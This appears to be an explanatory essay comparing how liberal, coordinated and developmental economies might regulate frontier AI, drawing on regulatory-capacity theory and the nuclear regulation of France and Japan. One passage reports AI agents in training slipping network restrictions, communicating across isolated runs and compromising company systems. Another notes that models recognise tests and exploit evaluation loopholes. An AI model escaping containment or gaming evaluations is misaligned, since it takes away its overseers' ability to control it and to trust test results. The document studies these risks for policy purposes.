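# Which national political economies are best equipped to regulate frontier AI risk

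## What must a state be able to do to regulate frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, whose misuse or malfunction could cause large-scale harm. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models. Since the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments have been trying very different ways to oversee them.

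A country's political economy is how it organises its economy and the state's role in it, including how firms coordinate with one another, how officials deal with industry, who represents workers, and who writes the technical standards that products must meet. Germany and the United States are both rich democracies with market economies, but they do all of these things differently. The question is whether such differences affect a country's ability to regulate frontier developers and, if so, which arrangements help most.

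### The models and the risks

Legislators need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". *California SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 law archived online by AGORA, defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law targets "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that such a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and the legislators expected their definition to become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change it.

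Three risks dominate the discussion. The first is cyberattack, in which a model finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The second is biological misuse, in which a model gives someone expert help in making or releasing a pathogen. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own and people can no longer count on being able to steer it, limit it or shut it down.

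Loss of control was the most speculative of these until the summer of 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that engineers had meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Humans regained control. But a panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this incident gave no assurance of stopping the next, as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

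### Monitor, license, constrain

A state that wants to reduce these risks has three tasks. One is monitoring what developers do. Aviation relies heavily on incident reports for this. When two airliners pass too close, the crews file a report, and investigators learn from the near miss without waiting for a crash. California's legislators adopted the same approach for frontier AI. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Starting the clock at discovery is a weakness, because a developer may see signs of an incident well before it recognises what they mean. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, understood its wider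 significance only after an audit in July.

Licensing makes an activity depend on prior approval. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, so the company has to produce the evidence first. A state could require AI developers to get a licence before a large training run, before using a model internally, or before releasing it to the public. California's law requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model, but the developer does not need approval. Analysts at the California Assembly described the law as "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

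To constrain is to stop or change an activity already under way. After a crash, an aviation authority can ground every aircraft of the same type until the maker has fixed the fault. The AI equivalent would be an order to halt a training run, withdraw a model or cut off an agent's access to the internet. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard this power as what present arrangements lack, because companies build the models and decide what to do with them, while independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They count someone as having control only if that person can intervene in time to change the outcome.

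### The five parts of regulatory capacity

Political scientists call a state's ability to do this sort of work regulatory capacity. Bach and Newman (2007) used the idea to explain why Europe was increasingly shaping global rules. They argued that the growth of regulatory institutions inside Europe could explain this, and that the usual explanation, the size of the European market, could not.

Two years earlier, Bach and Newman (2005) had defined capacity in *Even Giants Need a Club* as a jurisdiction's ability to write rules for its own market, check whether firms follow them and enforce them. They gave it three components. Expertise means trained staff, a budget and experience. Coherence means that one body is clearly in charge, so that rival agencies do not pursue conflicting aims. Statutory sanctioning authority is the legal power to punish, for instance by fining a firm or shutting it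 out of the market. Their later paper on medicines and cosmetics, *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008), uses the same three components under slightly different names.

The components multiply rather than add. Suppose one regulator scores 0.9 out of 1 for expertise, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for legal power, while another scores 0.6 on each. The first ranks higher if the scores are added (1.9 to 1.8), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (0.216 to 0.081). A zero on any component makes the product zero.

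The evidence for the theory comes from case studies. Between 1983 and 1991 the American stock market went from almost five times the combined size of the main European markets to less than twice. Yet American regulators began deliberately exporting their rules in this period, and they continued to rebuff European demands in the early 1990s. Bach and Newman credit the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had the staff, mandate and powers to press its case. They compared only two industries in that paper and judged capacity from the history rather than measuring it, so the result is suggestive.

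To hold a frontier developer to account, a state needs reach, legal authority, expertise, access to information, and autonomy. This is a somewhat different problem from getting a large market's rules adopted abroad.

Reach means that the developer has people, assets or customers that the state can act on. Bach and Newman left market size out of capacity and treated it as raw power that a state needs capacity to use. For frontier AI it makes more sense to count reach as part of capacity, because a government that can send inspectors to a developer's headquarters has very different options from one that can only threaten its sales. Reach still needs separate attention when comparing countries, since it depends largely on where the companies happened to grow up and is weak evidence of the quality of officials.

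Legal authority covers Bach and Newman's sanctioning power and coherence, since an identifiable body must have the power to demand, refuse and forbid. Expertise means the same here as in their scheme, where it includes competent monitoring. They treat access to information mostly as a by-product of expertise. With frontier AI, a state can have expertise without access, because even the best engineers in government cannot assess a model they aren't allowed to examine.

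Autonomy is the ability to act against the wishes of the regulated firms. Bach and Newman's scores do not include it, although their 2008 paper draws on research on bureaucratic autonomy. The opposite of autonomy is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Capture is a particular concern with frontier AI because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, governments depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

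Lacking one of the five parts entirely is less certain to prevent a state from regulating than Bach and Newman's formula implies. For example, a developer may voluntarily let government testers examine its models, which gives the state information even if it has no legal authority to demand it. However, the developer can end that access when it no longer finds it convenient.

### Strict rules, weak regulators

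A state's capacity to regulate frontier AI is separate from the strictness of its rules, meaning how much they demand of developers. A country could make it a crime to train a frontier model without a permit but have little capacity to enforce this law if its permit office employed eleven lawyers and no engineers, every frontier developer were abroad, and officials learned about new models from the newspapers. Its rules would be among the strictest in the world and would change almost nothing. A neighbour with no permit law could have far more capacity if two developers had their headquarters there, two hundred government engineers tested models before release, and an old product-safety statute allowed a minister to order a dangerous product off the market within a day. That country would demand very little of developers, but if its parliament passed stricter rules, officials could enforce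 them within weeks.

Risk & Regulation's *Capacity in Regulation* notes that regulators increasingly recognize that an agency's formal statutory powers reveal little about how well it performs. Before California's 2025 law, members of the public who commented on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) questioned the government's technical expertise, and some warned that guardrails might be ineffective or even counterproductive at the current level of capacity. A rule that nobody can check may well be worse than no rule if it leads the public to believe that compliance is being monitored.

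Some strict rules also build the state's capacity to regulate, though a ban without inspectors does not. A duty to report incidents, for example, places a demand on developers and gives the state information.

### What is unusual about frontier AI

Very few organisations build these models. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes 59 of the notable AI models produced in 2025 to American institutions, 35 to Chinese ones and 13 to the rest of the world. It attributes 91% of the total to the private sector. This makes regulation easier in one respect, since an inspector could visit every important developer in a few weeks. But it also means that most governments have no frontier developer on their territory, and those that do face a small number of very large companies.

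Those companies also hold most of the knowledge. The UN panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, whereas the medicines and aircraft industries have rigorous independent assessment. Some of the most important models may never reach the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a model a company uses to automate its own research may be more capable than anything it has released, and that the company has legitimate trade secrets to protect when a regulator asks about it. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers carry out those assessments themselves.

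It is difficult to hire people who could check such assessments. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of AI specialists in the American federal government, which cannot match the industry's pay. AI companies are willing to help officials, but their advice is partly shaped by their own interests. A government that lacks expertise can therefore lose its autonomy from the companies it regulates.

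AI capabilities may also advance faster than legislatures can respond. The UN panel reports one estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in the two years a legislature might take to pass a major law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. About three months later, the OpenAI agents began slipping past their restrictions. The incident did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining it, but few people would now state the report's judgement so calmly. The panel and the report both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those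 who wait for proof may get it too late.

Any licence would depend on testing, which is also becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Drug regulators do not face this problem, because a pill cannot recognise that it is in a trial and behave differently.

Finally, models cross borders easily. A company can run a model on servers in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, whose regulators never see the servers. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. An open-weight model's safeguards are easier to remove, and its developer cannot see what people do with it. Nobody can recall it after release, whereas an aviation authority can ground an aircraft type because every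 aircraft is registered and has to land. The state's main chance to act on an open-weight model itself therefore comes before publication, which makes licensing far more important than constraint.

### Why the organisation of the economy might matter

Bach and Newman class regulatory capacity with a country's financial system, corporate governance and industrial organisation, as an institution that grows out of slow political processes, sometimes over generations. Officials facing a new problem have to work with the institutions they inherit. If that is right, the speed of AI development makes those institutions more important, because no government has time to build new ones from nothing.

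This gives some reason to expect that the type of capitalism matters. In a liberal market economy such as the United States, firms coordinate mainly through markets and contracts. In a coordinated market economy such as Germany, they coordinate largely through associations and long-term ties. In a developmental state such as post-war Japan, a skilled bureaucracy steers industry towards national growth. Regulators in these systems could plausibly differ in their powers, their sources of information and their closeness to firms.

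Bach and Newman's own cases, though, show that regulatory capacity varies between industries as well as between countries. For decades the FDA was the world's leading drug regulator, and most foreign manufacturers feared it more than their own national authorities. Over the same period, US cosmetics companies mostly regulated themselves, and European officials wrote the rules that other countries copied.

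## How could the type of capitalism affect a country's regulators?

Two theories try to explain why countries organise their economies differently. One focuses on firms and the relationships they depend on, and the other on the state and the goals it sets. Neither deals with dangerous technology, so any prediction about regulators needs a further argument, which researchers have only partly tested.

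### How firms deal with one another

Hall and Soskice set out the theory centred on firms in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). They argue that a company's success depends on managing five kinds of relationship. It bargains with workers over pay and conditions. It needs people with the right skills, who have to decide whether those skills are worth learning. It has to persuade investors that their money is safe. It deals with suppliers, customers and other firms over orders, technology and technical standards. It also has to get its employees to cooperate and share what they know.

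Each of a firm's relationships, such as those with its workers and investors, leaves somebody open to exploitation. A firm that spends three years training an apprentice may lose her to a competitor that trained nobody. An investor may back managers who hide bad news. Countries differ in how their firms deal with these problems.

In liberal market economies, firms coordinate mainly through markets and contracts. Americans mostly learn general skills in schools and colleges, because employers are reluctant to pay for training that benefits a rival. Investors judge a firm by its published accounts and share price.

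In a coordinated market economy, firms rely much more on what Hall and Soskice call strategic coordination, in which each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. German employers' associations press large firms to take on apprentices, watch for those that free-ride, and negotiate with trade unions over what the apprentices should learn. German investors learn about a firm from its business partners, from other companies that own its shares and from industry associations, so they can overlook a bad year's results. This cooperation needs institutions that let firms exchange information, monitor one another and punish those that don't cooperate.

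These differences affect how firms respond when a rising currency makes their exports more expensive abroad. British firms tend to pass the increase on to foreign customers to protect their profits, whereas German firms hold their prices and accept lower returns to keep their customers. Hall and Soskice's explanation is that British firms' access to capital depends on current profits and they can lay off workers fairly easily if sales fall, while German firms have more patient lenders and find layoffs difficult.

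The example also illustrates institutional complementarity, in which the presence of one institution increases the returns from another. Patient finance makes long-term employment affordable, and long-term employment gives workers a reason to learn skills that only their own firm or industry can use. In the United States, by contrast, easy hiring and firing complements a stock market that quickly moves money from declining firms to growing ones.

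If institutions reinforce one another like this, countries should fall into clusters. Hall and Soskice classed six large rich economies as liberal (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland) and ten as coordinated (Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria). They left France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey in an ambiguous group. For the same reason, a single institution copied from abroad may work less well than hoped. Hall and Soskice expected a British government to raise skills more by expanding formal education than by imitating German apprenticeships, because Britain lacks the associations that make them work. A regulator copied from another country could fail in the same way.

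The theory may help to explain where frontier developers are. Hall and Soskice argued that liberal economies are better at radical innovation, because firms can hire specialists quickly, dismiss them if a project fails, raise venture capital and buy other companies, while coordinated economies are better at steady improvement. European patent data for 1983–84 and 1993–94 fitted this. American inventors specialised in fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors, and German inventors in fields such as machine tools and transport. Two countries are weak evidence for a general law, and the theory, which was built on rich market economies, doesn't account for China's many notable AI models. But if the argument is right, the institutions that produce arm's-length regulation in the United States also helped to bring frontier developers under its regulators' jurisdiction.

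### How states steer industry

Johnson (1982) introduced the idea of the developmental state in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Johnson argued that every state intervenes in its economy, so the useful questions are how and for what purpose. A regulatory state such as the United States sets rules for competition. It may restrict the size of firms, but it has no official view about which industries the country ought to have. A developmental state has such a view and organises its policy around it.

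Japan's officials had strong influence over companies through technology licensing and finance. Until the country began to open up to foreign capital in the late 1960s, no foreign technology entered Japan without MITI's approval, and the ministry routinely pressed sellers to lower their royalties. Officials used this licensing system to judge whether a technology would help Japanese industry, not whether it was safe. Companies also depended on finance that the government could influence. In 1972, large Japanese companies got only about 16% of their capital from their own resources, compared with 52% for American companies when Johnson was writing. The Japanese companies borrowed the rest from banks that depended on the Bank of Japan, which was in effect an arm of the Ministry of Finance.

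The economic ministries recruited the best graduates of the best universities. Most officials retired between the ages of 50 and 55, and many then took senior posts in private companies, banks and public corporations. The government therefore had unusually capable staff who knew industry well and could expect to work in it after they retired.

Few countries have built a developmental state. *Escaping the periphery* (Wade, 2018) traces the successes in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to unusual pressures after the Second World War. Their leaders feared nearby communist states, had little land or energy, and needed exports to pay for industrial and military imports. The World Bank concluded in 1993 that policies promoting particular industries generally did not work in East Asia and that openness to trade explained most of the growth. Wade disputes this, noting that average income rose from about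 10% of the American level to 70% in South Korea between 1970 and 2010, and from 20% to 80% in Taiwan. If Wade is right that the successes came from these unusual pressures, a government cannot simply decide to build a developmental state when a new technology arrives.

The economist Alice Amsden, who studied South Korea, stressed that the state gave firms subsidies in return for meeting performance targets. For this to work, officials had to check whether firms had met the targets and be willing to withdraw support if they had not. These tasks resemble the monitoring and constraining that regulators do.

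In *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans (1995) compared how Brazil, India and South Korea promoted their computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Like Johnson, he thought it fruitless to argue about how much a state intervenes, and instead asked how it intervenes. His answer centres on embedded autonomy, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as a combination of "coherent internal organization and close links to society". Officials need links to industry to know what firms can do, but without a common purpose those links can easily draw them into private deals. South Korea had the right combination, Zaire had a predatory state that extracted wealth and gave nothing back, and Brazil and India lay in between.

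Embeddedness helps a regulator get information from firms, and autonomy keeps it from giving up too much in return. However, Evans studied only the promotion of industrial growth, where officials want much the same thing as firms. A safety regulator sometimes has to stop a firm from doing what it most wants to do, which may break ties that lasted through years of shared success.

### From economic theory to regulation

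Researchers have only occasionally connected theories about types of capitalism to the study of regulation. Levi-Faur, in *Regulatory capitalism*, complains that scholars of regulation seldom analyse capitalism and that scholars of capitalism seldom analyse regulation. Hall (2015), in *Varieties of Capitalism*, lists economic performance, policy making and the distribution of well-being, but not safety, as outcomes that research on types of capitalism tries to explain.

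Coordinated economies give regulators ways to get information from firms. Firms are reluctant to share secrets with a government because officials may later use them against the firm. Hall and Soskice argue that business associations can overcome this reluctance. An association answers to its members, so they trust it with private information, and it can monitor them and put gentle pressure on those that misbehave. The government then lets the association handle part of the administration. In AI, a trade body might collect reports of near misses from rival developers and pass on the patterns without naming them. Employees with seats on a company's supervisory board, as in Germany, could also provide information.

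The same arrangement gives industry a veto. According to Hall and Soskice, firms share information only if they believe the government will keep its promises, and they are most likely to believe this when they can punish a government that breaks them. That power may come from influence within political parties or from the government's need for their help with many other policies. Strong governments can therefore do badly at this kind of policy. British ministers repeatedly failed to get firms to cooperate in reorganising industry because the British system concentrates so much power in the cabinet that firms did not trust its promises. A regulator that depends on industry's cooperation thus has good information about firms but limited freedom to act against them.

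How much information a regulator gets also depends on how firms coordinate. German firms cooperate within an industry. Japanese firms compete fiercely with others in their industry and share sensitive knowledge within families of companies that span several industries, so an industry-wide association in Japan may know less than a German one. Associations also matter to technical standards, and Jay Tate has compared national standards systems.

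Liberal economies usually lack business associations strong enough to help regulators, and the law may discourage rivals from cooperating. Until 1984, American firms that collaborated closely risked antitrust suits for triple damages. A regulator in such an economy needs its own engineers and clear legal powers. An agency independent of ministers can also reassure firms that the rules will not change after every election. Compulsory disclosure should work relatively well, since investors already depend on published information.

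In the United States, at least, much of the remaining regulation happens through lawsuits. The political scientist Robert Kagan called this style of government adversarial legalism, in which people make policy, enforce it and settle disputes largely through litigation driven by the parties' lawyers. Outsiders can sue without a minister's permission, and a court can force a company to hand over internal documents that no regulator has seen. But most suits for damages come after the harm, which is a serious drawback when the harm could be a catastrophe. Companies can also sue regulators, and a regulator that expects a long court battle over every order may issue fewer of them.

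State-led economies should be able to act quickly because officials already control money and permits that firms need, but those officials may put growth first. Johnson compared a developmental state to a general, who is judged by whether he wins. Japan kept pursuing rapid growth long after its severe pollution was widely known. Once the government made pollution a priority, it dealt with the problem more effectively than the United States did in the 1970s. If frontier AI follows that pattern, a developmental state will regulate late but strictly. Japan's nuclear regulator is a harsher test of state-led regulation, because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

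Johnson also thought that developmental states handle routine problems best and that regulatory states are better at critical ones. Clear procedures and clear executive responsibility help officials act when a problem is unfamiliar. A developmental state may drift if its goals no longer fit the circumstances, as he thought Japan did after the American economic shocks of 1971 and the oil shock of 1973. Frontier AI is not a routine problem for any state, so Johnson's argument counts against the common assumption that a state used to guiding industry will find AI easy to govern.

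Capture is possible in all these systems. Levi-Faur distinguishes personal ties between officials and business from the state's deeper dependence on business for investment and growth. A country can reduce the ties by stopping officials from moving straight into industry, but it can do little about the dependence, which grows as AI companies account for more of the economy.

### Do regulators actually differ?

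*The formal independence of regulatory agencies and Varieties of Capitalism* (Guardiancich and Guidi, 2014) is the most direct test of whether the way a country's economy is coordinated affects how much independence its laws give to independent regulatory agencies. These are public bodies with regulatory powers that voters do not elect and ministers do not directly run. The study used a dataset by Fabrizio Gilardi, who scored agencies from 0 (the government does the regulating itself) to 1 (full independence) on matters such as how long their heads serve, whether ministers can dismiss them, and who controls the budget. The sample covered 102 regulators in 16 Western European countries and seven fields, from telecoms to food safety, in 2001–03. The average score was 0.42.

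Politicians could either accommodate their type of capitalism or compensate for it. Suppose they accommodate it. Firms in liberal economies cannot rely on their associations to tell them what regulators will do, so they want an agency that politicians cannot interfere with. Well-organised firms in coordinated economies need this less. In countries between these two types, unions and companies are strong enough to make demands but too divided to reach agreements, so they look to ministers to broker them, and agencies should be least independent there. If politicians compensate instead, they would give agencies the most independence in the in-between countries, to reassure investors who expect trouble.

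Guardiancich and Guidi measured coordination in two areas. Their measure for corporate governance, which captures how far firms depend on networks of shareholders and banks, had no clear effect. The coefficient was −0.115 with a standard error of 0.102, so the data are compatible with no relationship at all. Their measure for the labour market did have an effect. It combines job turnover with how centrally unions and employers bargain over wages, and runs from 0 to 1. If c is a country's score, their preferred model estimates that coordination changes an agency's independence by

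−1.197c + 0.956c²

after allowing for the field of regulation, the size of the country and its economy, the number of political actors able to block a change of policy, and the chance that a government with different views will replace the present one. The standard errors are 0.255 and 0.229, so both terms are clearly different from zero. Together they make a U-shape. Predicted independence is 0.74 in the most liberal economies, 0.47 in coordinated ones and 0.36 in the middle, which fits the idea that politicians accommodate their type of capitalism.

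The U is lopsided, with its lowest point where c is about 0.63, near the top of the range that Guardiancich and Guidi call intermediate (0.33 to 0.67). The curve is almost flat there, so a moderately coordinated country just above 0.67 gets nearly the same prediction as one just below it. The predictions differ much more between liberal and other economies than between coordinated and intermediate ones.

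The pattern held in every version of the model that included labour-market coordination, and it still held when agencies with an especially large effect on the results were removed. But Britain was the only liberal economy in the sample, so the top of the curve is based only on British agencies. Ireland, which Hall and Soskice had classed as liberal, scored as highly coordinated because its unions, employers and government were negotiating national agreements at the time. The sample also leaves out the United States, Japan and South Korea. Guardiancich and Guidi cite case studies suggesting that agencies in Canada and New Zealand are about as autonomous as British ones, which gives the finding a little more support.

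Individual fields mostly follow the pattern. Britain's electricity regulator scored 0.64 for independence, against averages of 0.57 in coordinated countries and 0.46 in intermediate ones. In food safety the figures were 0.41, 0.24 and 0.09. Competition authorities did not fit, as they were slightly more independent in intermediate countries (0.44) than in coordinated ones (0.37). Guidi found something similar in an earlier study of competition authorities in 27 EU states, where politicians seemed to be compensating after all.

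All these scores are based on what the law says. Three other studies reviewed by Guardiancich and Guidi looked at what happens in practice. Mark Thatcher's 2007 comparison of Britain, France and Germany found that EU law was making agencies formally more independent almost everywhere, but that the French state and German industry kept much of their old influence. Martino Maggetti's 2007 study of 16 agencies in ten countries found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for real independence from politicians. In a highly coordinated economy, agencies could be independent in practice without it, perhaps because politicians, firms and other interested groups kept one another in check. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013), using a larger sample from 17 countries, found that formal independence did predict actual independence but economic coordination did not.

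These findings can be reconciled if coordination reduces an agency's formal independence but, through the mechanism Maggetti describes, increases its independence in practice, so that the two effects roughly cancel out. German regulators fit this explanation, since they have little independence on paper but appear to have a good deal in practice. It is a conjecture, because nobody has tested both effects on the same data.

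Another problem with applying this work to frontier AI is that Gilardi's scores mainly measure independence from politicians, whereas the greater worry is whether a regulator is independent of AI developers. An agency that is independent of ministers may have nobody to protect it from a powerful industry. Maggetti suggested that an agency with little independence from politicians should have a lot from the firms it regulates, because it cannot serve both. If so, a low score could sometimes mean that a regulator is more independent of the firms.

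### Objections to using these theories

Hall and Soskice expected institutions to evolve, and said that even established forms of cooperation decay unless people keep renewing them, though critics often call their types static. The changes have been large. Guardiancich and Guidi describe Germany and Sweden moving towards more decentralised wage bargaining in the 1990s, and the Irish system of national agreements they measured ended in 2008. It is therefore sensible to classify a country by how its institutions work now and to be wary of old labels.

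Another criticism is that the theory bases its account of coordination on established manufacturing industries, where dozens of firms have worked with the same associations and unions for decades. This is a serious objection for frontier AI because an association can only pass on what its members know, and most coordinated economies have no frontier developer. Where there are developers, they are too few for a regulator to need an association. The coordinated model may therefore be more useful for regulating the many companies that apply AI than the few that build the most capable models.

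Two types may also be too few. Schneider's *Comparing Capitalisms* (2007) added network economies, which rely on trust, and hierarchical economies, which rely on command, to the types that rely on markets and negotiation. China is even harder to classify. Johnson distinguished Japan's developmental state from Soviet-style command economies, in which planning had become an end in itself, and present-day China fits neither description. For any country, it is more useful to ask which channels its regulators actually use than to spend long on its label.

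Formal independence is also only a small part of regulatory capacity, and it is uncertain whether it produces better regulation. Guidi, Guardiancich and Levi-Faur (2020), in *Modes of regulatory governance*, noted that only a few studies had addressed the question, without conclusive results. The case for the statistical work is that formal independence is easy to compare across countries and that legislators can change it. But what governments write into law is only a modest guide to what their regulators can do.

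The industry may matter more than the country. Guidi and colleagues observe that the same industry in different countries often has more in common than different industries in the same country. In the earlier regression, telecoms regulators scored 0.42 higher than environmental ones, other things equal, a wider gap than the 0.38 between the most liberal economies and the intermediate ones. The earlier contrast between American drug and cosmetics regulation also fits this pattern. But most governments have no established regulator for frontier AI. Until they do, officials are likely to fall back on the habits of other parts of the state, so national differences could matter more at the start than later.

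The label "liberal" may be most misleading for the United States. The political economist Linda Weiss has argued that American national security agencies have been central to the country's technological lead through their funding, purchasing and partnerships with firms. Johnson made a related point in 1982, when he wrote that MITI's real American counterpart was the Department of Defense rather than the Department of Commerce. Defence officials had goals, money and close relations with contractors, much like Japan's economic ministries. Hall and Soskice could fairly reply that they were classifying how firms coordinate, not how the state buys weapons. But the security agencies' role matters for regulating frontier AI, because the American government may have little civilian machinery for supervising developers and yet have considerable expertise and leverage in those agencies. They are also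 used to secrecy and have a strong interest in using the technology themselves.

### What each type of economy should be good at

The predictions below extend the arguments of Hall and Soskice and of Johnson to the three regulatory tasks. Hall, Soskice and Johnson did not make predictions about AI regulators themselves. The last row gives evidence that would count against each prediction.

| | Liberal market economy | Coordinated market economy | Developmental state |
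|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Disclosure rules and lawsuits bring facts into the open. Officials learn little more unless they have their own engineers and a legal right to inspect. | Associations and employee representatives pass on inside knowledge, but only about firms that belong to the system and trust the government. | Officials know favoured firms well through funding and personal ties. They pay more attention to progress than to danger. |
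| License | An independent agency can refuse approval if a statute clearly allows it. Firms challenge refusals in court. | Firms help to write the criteria and mostly comply. Agreement takes time and refusals are rare. | Officials can set up a licence quickly because they already approve investments. National champions get lenient treatment. |
| Constrain | Regulators act firmly when their powers are clear or the harm is visible. Otherwise litigation slows them down. | Regulators negotiate changes step by step. Organised firms can resist a sudden order to stop. | The state is slow to see a problem and forceful once its leaders make safety a priority. |
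| Evidence against | Developers give officials deep access for years without legal compulsion. | A regulator halts an activity at once over the objections of organised industry. | Officials stop a favoured firm before any serious harm has occurred. |

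## What does nuclear power show about close ties between state and industry?

France, Japan and the United States generate nuclear power mainly with light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and derive from American designs. The three countries organised their nuclear industries very differently, so nuclear power is a good test of the predictions about monitoring, licensing and constraining. In France, one state-owned utility bought its reactors from one builder. In Japan, regional monopolies, most of them private, ran the plants under a ministry that wanted more built. In the United States, dozens of utilities chose among several manufacturers, and opponents could contest each project at a public hearing.

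### France

In 1974, after the first oil shock, the French government decided to rely on nuclear power for most of the country's electricity. Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, ordered the reactors and Framatome built them. Engineers from the Corps des Mines, an elite corps of state officials, held senior posts in the industry ministry, the atomic energy commission and the office that checked safety. Hall and Soskice classed France as ambiguous, but in this industry it behaved much like a developmental state.

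EDF ordered near-identical reactors in long series, and 58 of them started up between 1977 and 1999. Officials could review a design once and reuse the work across the series, and when one plant had a fault, engineers knew what to look for at the others. But reactors of the same design also shared its weaknesses. Late in 2021 EDF found corrosion cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one reactor. It had to shut down others to check them, and its nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than thirty years.

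For most of this period France had the same conflict of interest as Japan. The safety office, founded in 1973, belonged to the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Its technical advice came from an institute inside the atomic energy commission, which developed the technology. The government took the institute out of the commission in 2002, and a 2006 law turned the safety office into an independent authority. Its five commissioners each serve a single six-year term, so they don't need to seek reappointment.

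French officials were sometimes firm with EDF even before they became independent. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dykes at the Blayais plant, near Bordeaux, and flooded rooms that held safety pumps. Officials, who still answered to ministers, made EDF re-examine the flood defences at all its plants. Independence made it easier to confront EDF openly. In September 2017 the now independent authority ordered EDF to shut all four reactors at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, because an earthquake might break a canal embankment and flood the site. Officials acted against a favoured firm before any harm occurred, contrary to the developmental-state prediction that they would be slow to do so.

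In France's close-knit system, EDF and the safety officials also missed problems with quality records at the Le Creusot forge, which made large reactor components. They had trusted the records, but a 2016 audit found that some were irregular, including some that were decades old.

The French nuclear regulator kept its expertise when it became independent because France already had many trained engineers and the technical institute continued to advise the regulator. If a government set up an independent AI regulator without such people, the regulator would have little expertise.

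### Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,000 people and reported in July 2012. It called the disaster man-made and blamed regulatory capture. Its chairman, Kurokawa, later restated the case in *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018). He was defending his own commission's work, but *Lessons From Fukushima* compared four investigations and found that they broadly agreed on the fundamental problems.

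The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the successor to Johnson's MITI. Under the ministry's normal rotation, its officials spent a few years on safety and then moved on, often to posts that promoted industry. Few therefore stayed long enough to know a reactor as well as TEPCO's engineers did. An official who was hard on the utilities would soon be working with them again.

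The state lacked its own expertise, so it relied on the companies'. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines. The Diet commission found that this body told the utilities they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. As a result, TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for a prolonged blackout like the one the tsunami caused.

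Kurokawa and Ninomiya describe how TEPCO delayed a safety review of its Fukushima plant. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines, and the regulator told utilities to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO's interim reports in 2009 showed that four of the Fukushima reactors had very limited protection. The company then moved its own deadline for the final report from June 2009 to January 2016. The regulator knew that the plant needed reinforcing but did not pursue it. It had no legal power to make old plants meet new standards.

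In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of almost 16 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and built no defences against such a wave. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

In Japan, close ties between officials and the nuclear industry often failed to give officials good information, though Evans's idea of embedded autonomy suggests they should. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* reports that in 2002 four large nuclear companies admitted hiding evidence of cracks from the regulator, and that in 2007 seven of the 12 utilities admitted falsifying safety records. Officials had easy access to managers but few independent ways to check what the managers told them. The electricity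 companies' federation, which might have pooled knowledge about hazards, lobbied against new rules on TEPCO's behalf.

Strict rules did not make up for this. In its ten-year review, a separate body, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, compared Japanese regulation to homework. Officials set requirements for the events they had anticipated, companies met those requirements, and everyone treated this as proof of safety.

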